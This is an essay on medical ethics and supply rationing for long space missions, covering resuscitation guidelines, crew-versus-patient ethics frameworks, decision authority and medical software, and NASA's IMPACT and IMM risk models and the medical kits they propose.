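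Under the guideline, the crew should make an initial attempt at resuscitation even when the patient is unlikely to survive. Hinkelbein and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of astronauts would survive a sudden cardiac arrest in flight. Rescuers should start compressions if there is no working defibrillator. If there is one, they should use it when appropriate, even if they lack the skills or equipment to care for the patient afterwards.

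NASA's rules do put the rest of the crew first on one point. Rescuers should strap the patient to an electrically isolated surface before using the defibrillator, because a stray shock could injure a crewmate or damage the spacecraft's electrical systems. Any delay could matter to the patient, but this one should be short, and it prevents a serious danger to people the patient depends on. It is therefore much easier to justify than giving up on a patient to save drugs.

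The crewmember with the highest medical qualification decides whether to stop treatment, after consulting doctors on the ground if they can reply in time. Successful resuscitations often last less than 15 minutes, so near Mars a reply from Earth would usually come too late and the crewmember would have to decide alone. That crewmember might be a non-physician who has known the patient for years. Hinkelbein and colleagues, like NASA, allow stopping only when the attempt is futile. They describe stopping a futile attempt as an obligation to the crew, partly because it saves drugs and equipment for later emergencies.

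The researchers don't define futility, however, and their recommendation gives no number of minutes, test result or quantity of drugs at which the crew should stop treatment. Their section on ethics offers questions for reflection instead of recommendations. They note that futility has no clear boundary even on Earth, and that in space one death may jeopardise the whole mission, so the interests of the crew and the patient may conflict.

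A crew might want to stop treatment early to save its supplies, but if the patient is the pilot, they might want to continue long after the patient would have wanted them to stop. Hinkelbein and colleagues suggest that astronauts could record their wishes before flight, including orders not to attempt resuscitation. They leave open what the crew should do if following those wishes would put everyone else at risk, and call for an ethical framework designed for spaceflight.

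The guideline also makes no explicit recommendations for care after the heart restarts, because there is no evidence on intensive care in weightlessness. This care may take more supplies and crew time than the resuscitation. A resuscitation attempt could be over in half an hour, but a patient who survived it and remained unconscious might need oxygen, drugs and constant attention for days, with an uncertain chance of recovery. The crew would then need criteria for ending care far more than during the resuscitation, but the guideline covers only when to stop resuscitating.

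### Criteria that programmes must have but need not publish

Neither Revision C nor the resuscitation guideline contains usable criteria for ending treatment. Urbina works through 13 medical scenarios for the Mars mission, from a headache to decompression sickness, but none covers withdrawing care. The station plan that Stepaniak and colleagues describe starts with confirming that the crewmember has died, so it does not help a crew decide whether to keep treating someone who is still alive. The steps after confirmation are detailed, with forensic samples due preferably within four hours and no later than 12.

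Programmes may well have criteria in internal documents. V1 3010 requires the criteria to be available before flight, but it doesn't require NASA to publish them. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether they cover a treatable patient who needs scarce supplies or only patients who are beyond help.

There is a good case for setting criteria before launch. Nobody knows then who the patient will be, so the people writing the rules have less reason to favour anyone. The medical officer also would not have to invent a standard while a friend is dying. NASA says only that policy, procedures and training before flight "may be helpful".

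Criteria that are too rigid could also lead to deaths. Nobody can list every combination of illness, remaining supplies and time left in the mission. A rule to keep one course of each antibiotic in reserve might be sensible in the second month of a Mars flight. In the last week, following it could mean letting a patient die to save drugs that the crew would almost certainly bring home unused. A workable criterion would have to change during the mission, so someone would have to keep estimating how likely the rest of the crew was to need the supplies that the patient needs now.

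## Two ethics frameworks for long missions

Anyone writing criteria for rationing supplies on a Mars flight must first decide how much one crewmember may claim at the others' expense. Two published ethics frameworks deal with long missions. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, wrote one for NASA in 2014 that mostly covers whether to launch. Rajput and colleagues published the other, on medical decisions during the flight, in 2023.

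### Deciding whether to launch

A Mars mission would almost certainly break some of NASA's health standards. With today's technology, for example, a ship with proper shielding against space radiation would be too heavy to get there, according to Bousdoukou (2024). NASA asked the Institute of Medicine for an ethical way to decide about such missions. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Ethics Principles* (2014) lists six principles:

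- Avoid harm: NASA should take every feasible step to reduce the risks to astronauts, including risks it can't yet measure.
- Beneficence: NASA should consider what a mission offers to science, later astronauts and the public.
- Favourable balance of risk and benefit: the benefits should clearly outweigh the risks.
- Respect for autonomy: astronauts should decide voluntarily, with all the available information, whether to take part.
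- Fairness: NASA should treat like cases alike, share burdens and benefits fairly, and use fair procedures.
- Fidelity: society should stand by astronauts afterwards, since they took risks on its behalf.

The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework* (2014) describes three levels at which NASA would apply these principles. At the first level, NASA decides whether missions that fail its health standards are ever acceptable, and on what conditions. At the second, it decides whether a particular mission meets those conditions. At the third, it picks the crew, and each astronaut decides whether to go.

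The committee thought loosening the standards just to let a mission fly would be arbitrary, and it saw no good reason to write more permissive ones for long missions. It thought NASA should instead grant exceptions, rarely and one mission at a time. To qualify, a mission might have to offer exceptionally great social value, for instance, and be too urgent to wait.

In return, NASA would have a duty to tell astronauts what it knows about the risks, seek independent advice before approving a mission that falls short of the standards, and explain its decisions to the public. It should also keep learning from astronauts' health data while protecting their privacy, give them an equal chance to fly, and provide them with health care for life.

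Nearly all of this concerns risks that astronauts accept before launch. For the flight itself, the committee wanted NASA to spread risks within the crew as fairly as the different jobs allow, and to revise a mission if, say, an injury changes the balance of risk and benefit. But a mission could pass at all three levels without anyone deciding which of two sick crewmates gets the last course of a drug.

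### Deciding during the flight

Rajput and colleagues wanted to fill this gap. When they searched the literature on medical ethics in space, only the 2014 report fully met their criteria. They therefore reasoned mostly from general principles, and they recommend simulating ethical dilemmas on the space station before crews face them further out. They propose six principles of their own:

1. Base medical decisions on autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice.
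2. Give the crew guidance for cases in which those four conflict or are unclear.
3. Establish a chain of command, and update it for each mission or even each case.
4. Train crews regularly, including with simulated ethical dilemmas.
5. Explain how to resolve conflicts, for example through realistic case studies.
6. Address fidelity in all its forms, including what crewmates owe one another.

Three proposals need closer examination: treating the crew as a unit, letting the chain of command change from case to case, and allowing exceptions to telling the truth. Few people would object to the proposals for better training and more case studies.

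### The crew as a single entity

In their second principle, Rajput and colleagues call for a decision method "focused on the crew as a single entity". They may mean only that whoever decides should consider the effects on everyone, which is hard to dispute. But they could also mean that the crew should be treated like one patient, whose overall good is all that counts.

Taken that way, the principle has a serious flaw, because a crewmember who dies so that the others can save a drug for themselves gets nothing in return. A surgeon may remove a crushed leg to save a life because the same patient loses the leg and survives. The Institute of Medicine says that in surgery generally, the patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. Its committee wanted more care to avoid harm when the benefit goes to somebody else.

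Rajput and colleagues probably intended the milder meaning, because they also write that collective interests and mission priorities have weight alongside each person's autonomy and wellbeing. They don't say how much weight, which a crew would need to know.

The difference matters in their example of the injured astronaut who refuses an amputation. The rest of the crew may lose a colleague whose skills they need, and may also use weeks' worth of drugs, oxygen and labour on a patient whom surgery could have stabilised.

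If the crew's overall good were all that counted, there would be a case for operating on the patient by force. This would be a terrible thing to do to someone, and the risks would probably outweigh the benefits. Crewmates would have to restrain and sedate a person they live with, and a medical officer who might not be a surgeon would have to amputate a limb in weightlessness. The patient could die anyway, or survive but be unable to do the work the crew wanted to save them for. Everyone else on board would know that the crew might do the same to them.

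The crew can respect the refusal without giving the patient everything else they ask for. The Institute of Medicine describes autonomy as including a right to be left alone. That right covers refusing an operation, but not claiming every antibiotic on the ship instead. The crew could offer the share of drugs it would give any patient with the same chance of recovery, followed by comfort care. The patient should hear this before deciding, because someone who expects unlimited antibiotics might refuse an amputation they would otherwise accept.

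Some versions of the case remain hard. Pain or infection may leave the patient unable to decide, and the crew would then have to go by any wishes the patient had stated earlier. The argument for forcing treatment is strongest if the patient is the only person who can land the ship, but the crew would have to be confident that someone who had just lost a limb could still land it.

### The case for putting the crew first

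In disputes over supplies, the crew-first position is much stronger. Every crewmember, including the patient, depends on a working ship and on enough healthy people to run it. When someone falls ill also matters less than it seems to at the bedside, because an astronaut who needs an antibiotic in the twentieth month is no less ill than one who needed it in the fifth.

Astronauts also volunteer for a shared risk. The Institute of Medicine compares them to co-venturers, who take part in a risky project for goals that are partly their own. An astronaut who joins on those terms can't reasonably expect the others to accept any danger, however large, for a small improvement in that astronaut's chances.

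Neither argument justifies always putting the crew first. The crew's dependence on the ship is a good reason to protect the air supply, but a slightly higher risk to three healthy people may not threaten the ship. And when astronauts accept the risk of falling ill far from a hospital, that doesn't mean they have agreed to let crewmates withhold a drug that is on board.

NASA once considered a broader rule. According to Levin and colleagues, the 2014 version of its medical standard called for a policy on ending care when treatment was futile or when continuing it might put healthy crewmembers at risk. Because either condition was enough, a crew might have stopped treatment that was still helping the patient.

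Mission success is a weaker reason than crew safety for overriding duties to an individual patient, but the two often appear together. In 2007 the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe said that decisions would not always put a person's wellbeing above mission success, CBS News reported. Rajput and colleagues list both crew wellbeing and mission success as considerations that can outweigh duties to an individual. Counting mission success alongside crew safety may reflect how space agencies behave, but it conflicts with NASA's guiding philosophy of putting life before the mission, and it could let an agency defend a scientific goal as if it were a matter of safety.

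### The case for putting the patient first

Patients on Earth generally expect a doctor to act for them, and a patient who lets a crewmate sedate them has to trust that the crewmate is trying to make them better. That expectation has never been quite true in space. Under the space station's code of conduct, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Space Flight* rules, the lead flight surgeon has primary responsibility for the health of the entire crew, and so must also consider the other crew members when treating one of them.

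Trust also affects the crew's safety, because astronauts have reasons to hide symptoms. For the Institute of Medicine's *Exploring the Ethics of Space Medicine* (2001), part of the report *Safe Passage*, a committee spoke to physician-astronauts, who felt that "the best you can do is come out even" after seeing a flight surgeon, since anything they disclosed might keep them off a later flight. The committee also blamed a culture that associated illness with weakness, and a selection process so opaque that astronauts could attribute any lost assignment to their medical records.

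Rajput and colleagues give the example of a crewmember who hides an ailment to keep a spacewalk from being postponed. A crewmember who also expected to receive drugs last would have another reason to hide it. An infection discovered after a week may need more drugs and care than one treated on the first day, so a rule meant to save supplies could increase their use.

The size of this effect is hard to estimate. The 2001 committee relied on conversations and had no count of hidden illnesses, and the astronauts were mainly worried about future missions. NASA can't send anyone home from halfway to Mars, although a sick astronaut could still lose a place on the landing. Seriously ill astronauts would probably ask for help under any rule. The danger is greatest with early, mild symptoms, which a crew can often treat with the fewest resources.

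### What a crew can agree to before launch

A crew could seek a compromise between these positions by agreeing on rules before launch. In *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, the philosophers Lin and Abney argue for such planning with an extreme case. Four people are five days from Mars when tiny meteorites pierce the hull, leaving too little oxygen for all of them. If one person stops breathing immediately, the other three can live. If they wait a day, at most two can. The captain might volunteer, but may be needed for the landing. The doctor, the engineer and the scientist are all valuable to the people already on Mars. The crew could also draw straws.

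If we ignore the continuing leak, these figures fit a ship with enough oxygen to last one person between 15 and 16 days. Three people need 15 days' worth to reach Mars. If all four breathe for the first day, less than 12 days' worth remains, but three people would need 12 for the rest of the trip, so one more person would die if the crew spent a day arguing. Lin and Abney don't say whom the captain should choose, only that people should settle such questions beforehand, when panic is less likely to distort their judgment.

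In a drug shortage, an untreated patient dies of the illness, but in an oxygen shortage a healthy person has to die so that the others can breathe. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes among pushing a child into a swimming pool, failing to fence the pool, and failing to rescue a child who has fallen in. A crew drawing lots for its last antibiotics would be deciding whom to rescue. If it drew lots for oxygen and the loser refused to die, someone would have to kill them.

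An agreement on supplies could cover how much of each drug to keep in reserve, when to release it, whether the pilot has priority, and who decides. Everyone would give up some claim to treatment in return for protection later. Oregon set a precedent on Earth when it asked its citizens to help decide which health services to provide with limited resources. The Institute of Medicine cites this as an example of a fair procedure.

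But consent can't authorise everything. The Institute of Medicine notes that courts may refuse to enforce an extremely harmful contract even if people entered it voluntarily, and that a victim's consent isn't always a defence for the person who injures them. A signed agreement might not protect a crewmember who killed the loser of an oxygen lottery, and it shouldn't allow the crew to amputate the limb of someone who now refuses.

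How informed the consent could be is also debatable. Seylani, Galsinh and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the age of non-governmental space exploration*, question whether people can give informed consent to research in space when many of its risks are unknown. Bousdoukou asks whether agreeing to go to Mars is more like signing a waiver for a bungee jump or joining the first human trial of a treatment. A rationing rule, though, is easier to understand than the long-term effects of radiation. Astronauts could try it in simulations, taking turns as the patient, and then decide whether they still found it fair.

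Pressure to agree is a bigger problem. Flights are rare, and astronauts train for years to get one. Under a 2008 NASA rule that the Institute of Medicine cites, astronauts who declined to take part in research could lose their place on the mission. An astronaut who disliked a rationing rule might sign it for fear of a similar penalty. NASA could reduce this pressure by letting astronauts raise objections privately with someone who has no say in choosing the crew.

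The crew would also have some idea of who will benefit from each rule. The pilot knows that they would benefit from a rule favouring pilots. As genetic tests improve, most astronauts may learn that they are unusually susceptible to something, and one who knew they had a higher risk of blood clots would have a reason to oppose strict limits on blood thinners. Independent reviewers could check a crew's agreement for this kind of bias.

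### Whether an astronaut can back out

The Institute of Medicine describes an astronaut's consent as "binding and irrevocable" from launch. In context, this mainly means that astronauts can't leave mid-flight. The committee concluded that NASA therefore owes them more, including treatment during the flight and care afterwards, but it did not conclude that they lose the right to refuse treatment.

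The Code of Federal Regulations allows astronauts on the space station to withdraw from medical experiments at any time without giving a reason. Seylani and colleagues point out that this right protects people less in space than on Earth, since someone who leaves a study stays exposed to the same environment and perhaps to its long-term effects. But the crew can still stop performing experimental procedures on that person. The same right should apply to treatment, whatever the patient agreed to before launch.

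A rule for sharing supplies can't let people withdraw as soon as they fall ill, because it would then fail whenever the crew needed it and be unfair to anyone who had already gone without a drug under it. A reasonable arrangement would let patients refuse their own treatment at any time, but require the whole crew to agree to any change in the sharing rule. While somebody is waiting for a drug, the crew should change the rule only in that person's favour. Otherwise three healthy people could pressure a sick one to give up their share.

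### When crewmates may withhold the truth

An agreement also depends on people keeping their word. The 2014 committee used fidelity to mean what society owes astronauts. Rajput and colleagues extend it to what astronauts owe each other. But they also say a mission may require astronauts to withhold information, violate confidentiality or break promises.

Some exceptions are clearly right. If the pilot has a seizure and asks the medical officer to keep it secret, the officer should still tell the commander before the landing. But a general permission to break promises for the good of the crew or the mission would make advance agreements almost worthless. A patient might accept a smaller share of antibiotics because the others promised painkillers if the treatment failed, but would have little reason to accept if the others could later decide that the mission needed the painkillers more.

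Lying to a patient about supplies would be particularly harmful. A medical officer who wanted to avoid an argument might claim that a drug had run out while saving it for someone else. The patient couldn't challenge a decision they didn't know about, and if the lie came out, the crew would stop trusting the stock count. An exception for serious danger to life would cover the pilot's seizure without allowing deception for mission success.

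### Who decides when Earth is too far away

On the space station, a flight director on the ground runs the mission and the commander is the highest authority on board. The partner agencies decide before the flight who takes over if the commander can't continue. Levin and colleagues expect "medical primacy" to move gradually from Earth to the crew as missions go farther. Doctors on Earth could still help a crew on the Moon with urgent decisions, because the round-trip delay would be at most about ten seconds. For Mars missions, doctors on Earth would still screen astronauts and plan for illness, but the crew would have to handle emergencies.

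Rajput and colleagues want a clear chain of command so that people don't hesitate under stress. Medical decisions would normally involve the medical officer, the commander and the flight surgeon, but their order in the chain could change with the phase of the mission and the kind of care. Each crew would need a successor for the medical officer. A plan also needs to cover the commander's illness, since Mike Fincke was commanding the station when he lost his speech.

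The chain of command settles who makes a decision, but that person may have a conflict of interest. Commanders are responsible for completing the mission as well as for the crew's health, and a medical officer may be too close to a patient to stop treatment. The two could divide the decision, with the medical officer judging what treatment the patient needs and how likely it is to help, and the commander applying the agreed rule on supplies. Neither would decide about their own treatment.

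Updating the chain of command case by case, as Rajput and colleagues allow, could undermine this. Whoever was in charge during a dispute could hand the decision to someone who agreed with them. Planning for different phases and absences before launch would be safer, leaving case-by-case changes for situations nobody foresaw.

### Priorities and overrides in medical software

A program that advises the crew on treatment would need many of these choices made before launch, and its developers would make them if nobody else did. NASA should set the outer limits, taking independent advice and explaining its decisions publicly, as the 2014 committee recommended for exceptions to health standards. Within those limits, the crew should decide matters such as the size of the reserves. Developers may have to start work before NASA names a crew, so the crew's choices should be settings that astronauts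 can inspect and change.

The patient should always be able to refuse the program's recommendations, and the caregiver should be able to depart from its treatment advice. Changing the priorities is more serious because it affects everyone's future care. No single crewmember should have that power, not even the commander, who might be the patient or the patient's closest friend.

An override is useful only if the caregiver knows when to use it. Levin and colleagues want either a highly trained backup or a nearly autonomous medical system in case the medical officer becomes the patient. A novice working with such a system would probably follow its recommendations. If it recommends a shorter course of antibiotics than usual, both the novice and the patient should be able to see whether that is because a shorter course works just as well for this infection or because the rest is being saved for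 the crew.

### What the commander may see

Levin and colleagues also want the software to monitor the crew passively for early signs of medical or behavioural problems. It might then detect an illness before the astronaut tells anyone, which could reduce the danger from hidden symptoms but could also encourage people to take off their sensors.

The station's code of conduct bars crewmembers from using or disclosing a crewmate's medical information without consent, except to ensure the immediate safety of the crew or to protect the station, its equipment or its payloads. As written, the code can therefore allow a breach of privacy to protect an experiment, even though payload comes last in the mission priorities that Garcia-Gomez reports. Under NASA's *Crew Health Records* requirements, medical data must be available for operational needs but protected from disclosure without consent.

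The 2001 committee went further and argued that crew safety should come before individual confidentiality when NASA collects medical data. It compared astronauts to workers at the first nuclear power plant, who might have to wear radiation sensors and report symptoms. Safety designers would need that information, but in most cases the employer shouldn't see it. The Institute of Medicine wanted astronauts to have extensive input into what NASA collects.

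On a spacecraft, the program could follow the same approach by telling the commander what a crewmember can safely do without giving the diagnosis. "No spacewalks for three days" would usually be enough. If an astronaut developed a dangerous heart rhythm an hour before a spacewalk, the program should warn the commander at once. It should normally report a gradual decline in mood first to the astronaut and then, if the astronaut agrees, to the medical officer or a doctor on Earth.

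Astronauts would have to know these limits in advance. Smith (2024) warns in *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment* that they may not confide in a therapy program if they suspect mission planners will see their answers. The 2014 committee suggested anonymous reporting to encourage disclosure, but anonymity offers little protection in a crew of four.

Even the list of remaining drugs can reveal a diagnosis. The space station carries antidepressants. On a ship with four people, a commander who saw the supply shrinking might soon work out who was taking them. The program could instead show the full count only to the medical officer and alert the commander only when a drug falls below the reserve the crew agreed to keep.

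## Choosing the medical kit with NASA's IMPACT tool

Planners make some rationing decisions before launch, when they choose which supplies to pack. NASA built IMPACT (Informing Mission Planning via Analysis of Complex Tradespaces) to help them choose. The software estimates how much illness, injury and death to expect on a mission, then proposes a medical kit that fits on the spacecraft.

### From 119 conditions to one kit

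In *Quantifying Medical Risk on a Long Duration Lunar Mission*, Anderson, Fenbert and colleagues describe the tool and test it on a hypothetical mission. Two men and two women spend 203 days away from Earth, 168 of them on the Moon's surface, where pairs go on spacewalks twice a week.

IMPACT starts from a library of 119 medical conditions, each with a best case and a worst case. Appendicitis, for example, might clear up with antibiotics alone or need a procedure. Medical experts reviewed the research on every condition to estimate how often it occurs, how often it kills and how often the patient would need a hospital. They also listed what a crew would need to manage it. In *Introduction to the IMPACT Probabilistic Risk and Tradespace Analysis Tool*, Easter, Lehnhardt and Lemery describe two layers in this list: capabilities, such as inserting a drip, and the more than 600 specific resources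 they require, such as a catheter.

The program that does the calculations is MEDPRAT, the Medical Extensible Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tool. It is a Monte Carlo model that runs the mission hundreds of thousands of times. What happens to each simulated patient depends partly on whether the kit contains what they need. Averaging the runs gives three outputs:

- Loss of crew life: the expected number of deaths from medical conditions.
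- Return to definitive care: the expected number of events serious enough that the crew would want to get the patient to a facility able to resolve the condition.
- Task time lost: the crew time affected by illness or injury, in person-days.

The third output is the crudest because IMPACT counts a task as either fully impaired or not impaired at all. Anderson and colleagues therefore regard the total as an upper limit, since an astronaut with a sore shoulder, for example, may still get a lot done on a day that IMPACT counts as lost.

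In the last step, IMPACT searches for a kit. It starts with everything needed to treat every condition fully, then repeatedly removes the items that reduce risk least per kilogram or litre until the kit fits. McIntyre, Leinweber and colleagues report in *Novel Analytics and Parameter-Space Estimations for Human Spaceflight Medical Risk* that one search usually takes 8 to 15 simulations of 100,000 to 300,000 missions each. This method is quick but isn't guaranteed to find the best kit, because an item that looks dispensable early may become valuable once others have been removed.

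For the lunar mission, Anderson and colleagues set limits of 50 kg and 150 litres. With the resulting kit, the model predicted 0.008 deaths per mission (about one death in 125 missions), 0.30 events that would call for evacuation, and 103 lost days out of 812. Nearly half of those events were broken wrists, which doctors on Earth would normally treat with surgery. Anderson and colleagues concede that a real crew might splint the wrist and continue the mission.

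### How much a bigger kit buys

Medical supplies make a large difference in these models. In *Preliminary Medical Risk Estimates and Clinical Capability Needs for Late Artemis Missions* (2024), Hilmers, Thompson and colleagues compared a long lunar mission that carried all the medical equipment in the model with one that carried none. They expected 0.006 deaths, 0.3 evacuation events and 103 lost days per mission with all the equipment, and 0.097 deaths, 3.22 evacuation events and 708 lost days without it.

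No lunar crew could carry everything, though. A kit that treats every condition fully would weigh 445 kg, according to Nelson, Levin and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Medical System Size on Predicted Medical Risk*. Their estimates for an extended lunar mission show how the risks change with the size of the kit:

| Target weight of kit | Deaths per mission | Evacuation events per mission | Person-days lost |
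|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.0143 | 0.336 | 128 |
| 20 kg | 0.0121 | 0.317 | 115 |
| 30 kg | 0.0083 | 0.313 | 108 |
| 50 kg | 0.0069 | 0.298 | 101 |
| Full kit (445 kg) | 0.0060 | 0.290 | 90 |

Increasing the medical kit's mass from 10 to 50 kg roughly halves expected deaths. Adding another 395 kg would prevent less than one further death per thousand missions.

Neither team wanted to say what risk of death is acceptable, so both looked for the point where the curves flatten and extra weight adds little safety. Hilmers and colleagues put it at about 50 kg, Nelson and colleagues at 30 kg. By the table's figures, choosing 30 kg over 50 kg would mean 1.4 more deaths per thousand missions and seven more lost days per mission. That may be the right choice if the ship can use the 20 kg for spare parts that would save more lives. Someone has to compare the two uses, because the shape of the curve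 doesn't show which would save more.

Planners can also assess single items, such as an ultrasound machine. Mike Fincke used one to check his heart, but on a small spacecraft, taking one could mean leaving out several kilograms of drugs. McIntyre and colleagues used MEDPRAT to examine whether a crew should take a 5 kg machine, and whether a 1 kg version would change the answer. The first comparison took 56 searches and about a day and a half of computing.

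### The older model and its forecasts for Mars

IMPACT's predecessor is the Integrated Medical Model (IMM), which NASA began developing in 2008. It covers 100 conditions and works in much the same way, but NASA based it on the space station's equipment and surroundings. According to *Artemis II Mission Medical Risk*, NASA developed IMPACT because the IMM can't model missions to the lunar surface. Choosing kits by elimination also goes back to the IMM. *Optimizing medical resources for spaceflight using the integrated medical model* (Minard, de Carvalho and Iyengar, 2011) described the IMM's first module for doing this.

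*Quantification of Medical Risk on the International Space Station* (Walton and Kerstman, 2020) used the IMM to simulate six people on the station for six months. With regular deliveries, the chance that someone would need evacuation was 5%. Without them, it was about 15%, or roughly one evacuation every three years, which is close to the forecast that J.D. Polk quoted after Fincke fell ill. The station gets deliveries, so part of the gap between the forecast and the record may come from using a scenario without them.

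The forecasts for Mars are worse. *Estimating medical risk in human spaceflight* (Antonsen, Myers and colleagues, 2022) applied the IMM to a crew of four on missions of 730 and 1,195 days. Even with unlimited supplies of everything on the station, the chance of a medical death was above 1%, and the chance that someone would meet the evacuation criteria was above 10%. The paper concluded that the medical risk on a first Mars mission would at least equal the total risk astronauts faced on the Space Shuttle, which was about 1 in 90 per flight by the end of the programme.

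More recent runs give similar numbers. In *Assessment of Model Outcomes Between the Integrated Medical Model (IMM)*, Prelich, Gasiewski and colleagues (2025) compared the IMM with two versions of MEDPRAT. For Mars missions of 860 to 1,224 days with limited supplies, the newer version estimated a 1.2% to 1.7% chance of at least one death and a 21% to 40% chance of at least one evacuation event.

Antonsen and colleagues think the IMM's figures for Mars are probably too low, for several reasons:

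- The model treats every diagnosis as correct and every treatment as effective, although a Mars crew would have less help from Earth.
- A Mars ship would probably carry less medical equipment than the station does, and some of its drugs would degrade.
- Illness rates stay constant throughout the simulated mission, but weakened immunity, poorer food and long isolation could raise them.
- The simulations include few or no spacewalks. One spacewalk causes about as many muscle and bone injuries as three months of exercise on the station.
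- A simulated patient who needs evacuation leaves the mission, uses no more supplies and develops no further illnesses.

The last assumption matters most for conflicts between one patient's needs and those of the rest of the crew, because it removes from the simulation the patients who would use the most drugs and attention on a real Mars flight. The newer version of MEDPRAT corrects this by keeping them on board.

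Other evidence suggests that the model is too pessimistic. When NASA tested the IMM against station and shuttle records, the model predicted somewhat too many medical events on missions of 180 days or more. Both criticisms could be right, because Mars crews might fall ill less often than the model predicts but do worse when they do. Uncertainty about the totals matters less for choosing a kit, since an error that affects all kits equally won't change which one is best. An error that favours some items over others is more serious. For example, the model assumes perfect diagnoses, which might make diagnostic equipment look less useful than it is.

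### How many lost days equal one death

Users must set a goal before IMPACT can choose a kit. According to Nelson and colleagues, they can optimise one output or a weighted combination of several. For a combination, the software multiplies each output by its weight and looks for the kit with the best total (a weighted sum), so the weights determine how many lost days count as much as one death.

Suppose the kit has room for one more item. Item X would prevent 0.004 deaths per mission and save 5 days of crew time. Item Y would prevent 0.001 deaths and save 60 days. Both have the same effect on evacuations. X prevents 0.003 more deaths and Y saves 55 more days, so X is the better choice only if one death counts for more than about 18,300 lost days (55 ÷ 0.003).

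That is 50 years, more than an astronaut of 45 can expect to have left. Y would therefore win even if planners counted a death as the loss of every remaining day of that person's life and gave each of those days the same weight as a lost working day. But a day spent working slowly with a sprained wrist is a much smaller loss than a day of life, so a planner could reasonably set the exchange rate far above 18,300.

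There are also reasonable arguments for Y. Lost time can be dangerous if it delays a repair, and IMPACT's death figure wouldn't include any resulting deaths because it covers only medical ones. Anderson and colleagues also point out that if task time lost weren't among the outputs, the software would always choose lifesaving equipment over items that keep the crew healthy and working. The crew might then set off with a ventilator they almost certainly wouldn't need and too few painkillers to treat common injuries.

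A worse reason for choosing Y is that its benefits are easier to see. Over ten such missions, probably nobody would die of illness with either item, but NASA would notice the 550 extra days of work from Y. The extra deaths would become apparent only over hundreds of flights, although every crew would have faced the added risk.

Few published analyses state their weights. Anderson and colleagues weighted the three outputs equally, but equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the outputs are scaled. If IMPACT added up the raw numbers, one death would count the same as one lost day, and the 103 lost days would far outweigh the other outputs. The software presumably rescales the outputs first, but Anderson and colleagues don't explain how, and the method determines how many lost days equal one death. If each output is divided by its value with no medical equipment, the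 figures from Hilmers and colleagues make one death equal to about 7,300 lost days, or 20 years. If each is divided by its value with all the equipment, one death equals about 17,200 lost days, or 47 years. Y beats X in both cases.

Prelich and colleagues instead had the optimisation prioritise the crew health index, a measure of how well the crew can function, when choosing kits of about 9 kg for a 21-day flight on Orion. A death lowers this index mainly through lost working time, so it counts for less near the end of a mission. None of the kits included a defibrillator or a bag-valve mask (a hand-squeezed pump for someone who can't breathe). This may have been sensible given the 9 kg limit and a predicted death rate of 3 to 5 per 10,000 missions. All the kits included ultrasound gel but no ultrasound machine, which makes sense only if the gel had another use or the ship already carried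 a machine.

### Who bears the risk

The lunar kit that Anderson and colleagues generated included a defibrillator but no bag-valve mask, breathing tubes or ventilator, which a patient might need once the heart had restarted. Space medical kits have contained such equipment for decades, and the station has it now. The lunar kit held more lozenges, anti-inflammatory pills and nasal sprays than anything else, largely because the model predicted about 150 cases of irritation from lunar dust.

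Anderson and colleagues suggest that painkillers and antibiotics reduced total risk more than bulky breathing equipment would have, but they don't settle whether omitting the equipment was right. Their figures also need checking, because the text gives 0.0002 cases of respiratory failure per mission, fewer than the 0.0007 deaths from it listed in a table. Planners would need to know which number the software used before relying on its decision.

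Even if the numbers are correct, a total can't show how the kit divides benefits and risks among the crew. If the kit has lozenges but no mask, everyone gets a little relief, but all the harm from the missing mask falls on the one person who stops breathing. Nobody knows before launch who that will be, so all four astronauts might prefer the kit with the better total. That is a good reason to let planners use totals, but only if the risks are spread fairly evenly.

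Crewmembers often don't lose equal amounts of time. Most of the lost time on the lunar mission comes from spacewalk injuries, so a crewmember who stays inside would lose far less. The total would be 103 days whether each astronaut lost about 26 or two lost 50 each and the others hardly any.

Women and men may also fare differently with the same supplies. Prelich and colleagues simulated all-female and all-male crews of four on a Mars mission of two and a half years. With unlimited supplies, the IMM estimated the chance of an evacuation event at 11% for the women and 12% for the men. With limited supplies, it rose to 35% for the women and 23% for the men. Since the crews did about equally well with unlimited supplies, the gap must have come from shortages of things the women needed more. The newer version of MEDPRAT shows almost no gap (24% and 23%), so the IMM's result may not hold up. But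 planners who looked only at a mixed crew's total, 30% in the IMM, would have missed the possible difference.

Planners could address this by asking for each crewmember's risk as well as the total. They could then reject a kit that left one person much worse off, or add the few items that would help that person most. MEDPRAT already accounts for sex, dental crowns, contact lenses and who goes on spacewalks, which is much of the information required.

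### When one patient uses up the supplies

A kit's value also depends on who gets treated when something runs out, so the simulations need a rule for this. In the version of the IMM that Walton and Kerstman used, every illness happened on the first day of the mission. The program treated the most common conditions first and took crewmembers in the order of their numbers, which the modellers had assigned arbitrarily. If a common rash and a rare, deadly infection needed the same drug, the program treated the rash first. Nobody would recommend this rule to a real crew, and it was probably just convenient to program, but it affected the predicted number of deaths.

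Later versions follow the mission through time and subtract supplies as patients use them, so an early illness can leave too little for a later one. The IMM removes a whole course of treatment from the stock at once, while MEDPRAT removes each day's doses separately, so two patients can compete for the same drug.

In *The Effect of Heroic Medical Care on Mission Medical Outcomes*, Reyes, Kerstman and Lehnhardt used the IMM to measure how treating one very ill patient affects the rest of the mission. They simulated four people on a 540-day Mars mission with the station's medical kit and no deliveries. One crewmember develops a urinary infection that leads to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recovers after long treatment. The treatment uses up all of one strong antibiotic, all of one form of adrenaline and half the tablets of another antibiotic.

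When this happened on the first day, the chance of at least one later death rose from 0.95% to 1.39%, and the chance of at least one evacuation event rose from 13% to 20%. When it happened on day 405, the chances rose only to 1.09% and 15%. Reyes and colleagues concluded that heroic care harms later patients less than people might imagine, because a second catastrophe on the same mission is unlikely.

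This is some of the best evidence on how much treating one patient endangers the others, and it favours treating the patient. If the estimated increase in deaths is right, saving the supplies would prevent about one death per 230 missions. A crew trying to maximise the expected number of survivors should treat anyone whose chance of survival would rise by more than about half a percentage point. Even if every additional evacuation event on the way to Mars ended in death, the threshold would be only about seven percentage points. Most of those patients would probably live, since the criteria for evacuation also include permanent impairment and severe pain.

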